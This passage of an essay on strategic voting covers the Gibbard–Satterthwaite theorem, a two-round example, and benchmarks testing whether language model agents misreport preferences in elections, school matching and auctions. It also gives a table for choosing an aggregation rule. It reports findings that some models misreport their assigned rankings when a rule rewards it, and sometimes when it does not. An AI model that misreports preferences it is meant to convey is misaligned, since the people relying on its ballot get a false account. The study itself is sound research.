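All of this assumes that the ballots are sincere, but a voter can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their preferences. In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that this can happen under any rule that picks one winner from the voters' rankings without using chance, if at least three options can win and no single voter dictates the result. Gibbard also proved a more general result, which covers approval and score ballots, that a voter's best ballot sometimes depends on how the others vote.

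A two-round contest between the three models shows how this works. A meets B in the first round, and the winner meets C.

1. If everyone votes sincerely, X and Z vote for A in the first round, and A beats B by 2 to 1.
2. In the second round, Y and Z prefer C to A, so C wins. C is X's last choice.
3. If X votes for B in the first round instead, B beats A by 2 to 1.
4. X and Y both prefer B to C, so B wins the second round. X has swapped its last choice for its second.

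Whoever sets the order of the contests has even more power than X, because with sincere votes and these rankings, whichever job enters last wins.

The theorem has some exceptions. With only two options, voters can't gain by misreporting under majority rule. Nor can they gain when the rule picks the median, if preferences are single-peaked and voters report only their ideal. The same is true of random ballot, because a ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then the voter does best by naming its real favourite. However, the *Research Hub* of the Center for Election Science, which campaigns for voting reform, warns against choosing a rule only because it removes the incentive to misreport. It illustrates this with a made-up graph in which an ordinary rule does better with entirely strategic voters than random ballot does with entirely sincere ones.

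Strategic voting is hard to rule out, but one can try to measure how often it would benefit voters. Nokia's *designing fair elections for intelligent agents* describes simulating many elections from Netflix film ratings. For each voting rule, the researchers counted the elections in which some group of voters would gain by voting strategically. The company could do the same with rankings from its agents' earlier votes. The count would show how often misreporting could help, but not whether the agents would try it.

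### Do language models vote strategically?

Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues built a benchmark to test this. It has 600 elections, each with five voters and three to five candidates, and covers five voting rules, including plurality, the Borda count and approval voting. The prompt gives the model its "true" ranking, the other four ballots, the rule and the tie-breaking method. Software tries every ballot the model could submit, at most 120 rankings or 32 approval sets, to see whether any would give it a better winner. Such a ballot exists in half of the elections.

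The researchers plan to use four versions of the prompt. One asks for a sincere vote, one asks for the best result, one reminds the model that honesty matters in collective decisions, and one casts it as an expert in social choice. With four models, this makes 9,600 ballots. But the paper, from June 2026, reports no ballots from language models. It gives only the scores of three simple policies:

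| Policy | Finds a profitable misreport when one exists | Misreports when it can't help |
|---|---|---|
| Always vote sincerely | 0% | 0% |
| Pick a valid ballot at random | 22% | 93% |
| Check every ballot | 100% | 0% |

Random ballots, which involve no strategy, improve the result in 22% of the elections where that is possible. To count as strategic, a model would have to do clearly better than that and mostly vote sincerely when misreporting can't help.

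The benchmark's voters also receive their preferences from the prompt. A high score would show that a model can calculate how to get a result somebody else told it to want, which is useful to know about delegates. It wouldn't show whether model X would misreport a preference of its own.

Researchers have tested language models in two related settings, auctions and matching, where they also assign the preferences. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash rank partners in markets such as school admissions. Under deferred acceptance, when one school rejects a student, the next school on her list considers her as if she had ranked it first, so students can't gain by misreporting their preferences. The models nearly always reported truthfully under this rule. Under the Boston rule, schools fill their places first with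 students who ranked them first, so a student who ranks a popular school first and is rejected may find her second choice already full. The models misreported much more often under this rule.

This is the best evidence so far that language models misreport when a rule rewards it, but incentives don't explain all misreporting. Misreporting also can't help under another rule, top trading cycles, yet Gemini reported truthfully only about 70% to 90% of the time in most tests. Describing the same problem as a job market instead of school or nursery admissions lowered the average rate of truthful reports from 62% to 58%.

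Some misreports are mistakes. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) tested four older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, under deferred acceptance. On average, the models put between 1% and 8% of pairs of schools in the wrong order, although they had nothing to gain by doing so. Adding a short explanation that a rejection only redirects an application reduced the average error from 4.2% to 0.2%. Prompting the models to plan through the rounds made the rankings worse overall. So a company that finds false rankings should first check whether its agents understand the rule.

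The models' explanations did little to help distinguish mistakes from strategy. In an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, bidding one's true value is always best. The models often wrote that they would bid a little less to keep a profit, which makes sense only if winners pay their own bid. Reminding them that their bid doesn't set the price reduced the average error from $3.20 to $1.95, but they didn't repeat that point in any of the 600 plans they wrote afterward.

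The choice of model can matter as much as the rule. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) put two of Meta's models through the same auction, in which bidding truthfully is always the best strategy. The winning bid was exactly truthful in 1 of 30 runs with Llama 3.1 8B and in all 30 with Llama 4 Scout. An earlier run had made Llama 4 Scout look less truthful than it was, because the software recorded the first number in its answer as the bid, and that was often the number of a step in its reasoning.

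### Sincerity without a settled preference

An agent without a preference can't vote sincerely or strategically, because it has no preference to report or misreport. Telling it to vote honestly may change what it writes on the ballot, but won't make the ballot sincere.

It is less clear whether a ballot is sincere when the agent's preferences aren't settled. If X draws a new ranking for each answer, a ballot that reports the latest draw is sincere only in a weak sense, and two such ballots can contradict each other without either being false. The rates at which X chooses each option would describe its preferences more accurately, but no ranking can express them. If X forms its ranking only as it writes the ballot, there is no earlier ranking for the ballot to misrepresent.

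A delegate's ballot is truthful if it matches its client's preferences. A delegate that ranks B first when its client prefers A has misreported, but it may have done so to stop C, which the client hates, from winning. The client should decide in advance whether the delegate may misreport for this purpose.

The company could test X for strategic voting by changing the order of the contests. It would tell X how Y and Z rank the jobs and ask it to vote between A and B. In one version, the winner goes on to meet C, so X does best by voting for B. In the other, B has already beaten C and this is the final, so X does best by voting for A. If X switches its vote, following the majority wouldn't explain it, because Y and Z have the same rankings in both versions, and a habit of naming A wouldn't explain it either.

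A switch of this kind would be better evidence of a preference than a sincere ballot. The natural explanation is that X wants to avoid C and believes voting for B will do it, the sort of explanation interpretationists look for. If the prompt assigned X a ranking, however, the switch would show only that X can pursue a goal it was given. A failure to switch would show less, because X might value honesty or be bad at working out the consequences.

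### From finding to rule

The company can choose its rule from the table below. Before it sees the ballots, it should settle who the voters are, what the options are and which rule applies to each finding, because someone who has seen the ballots can choose the rule that produces the winner they want.

| Finding | Permissible rule | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| Each voter has a stable ordering | Pairwise comparison, or the Borda count if the list of jobs is fixed | If there is a cycle, report it, and settle it by a method agreed beforehand |
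| Each voter has a firm favourite but no ranking of the rest | Plurality | Don't name a runner-up |
| Each voter sorts the jobs into acceptable and unacceptable | Approval voting | The voters must set the cut-off themselves |
| Voters have views on some pairs only | Pairwise comparison with abstentions | Announce only results that hold however one fills the gaps |
| Answers vary, but the choice rates are stable across wordings and orders | Averaged choice rates, or random ballot | Don't describe a firm answer as a strong preference |
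| Strengths are comparable for an independent reason | Sum of scores | State the reason, since a good fit to the choices isn't one |
| Ballots carry principals' wishes | Any rule that suits the principals' own preferences, with votes counted by principal | Check the ballots with the principals |
| Ballots are judgements about a fact | Averaged probabilities, a majority, or the most accurate model alone | Call the result an estimate |
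| Answers depend mainly on position, wording or habit | None | Do not call this a vote. If the company needs a decision, it can make one itself or toss a coin |
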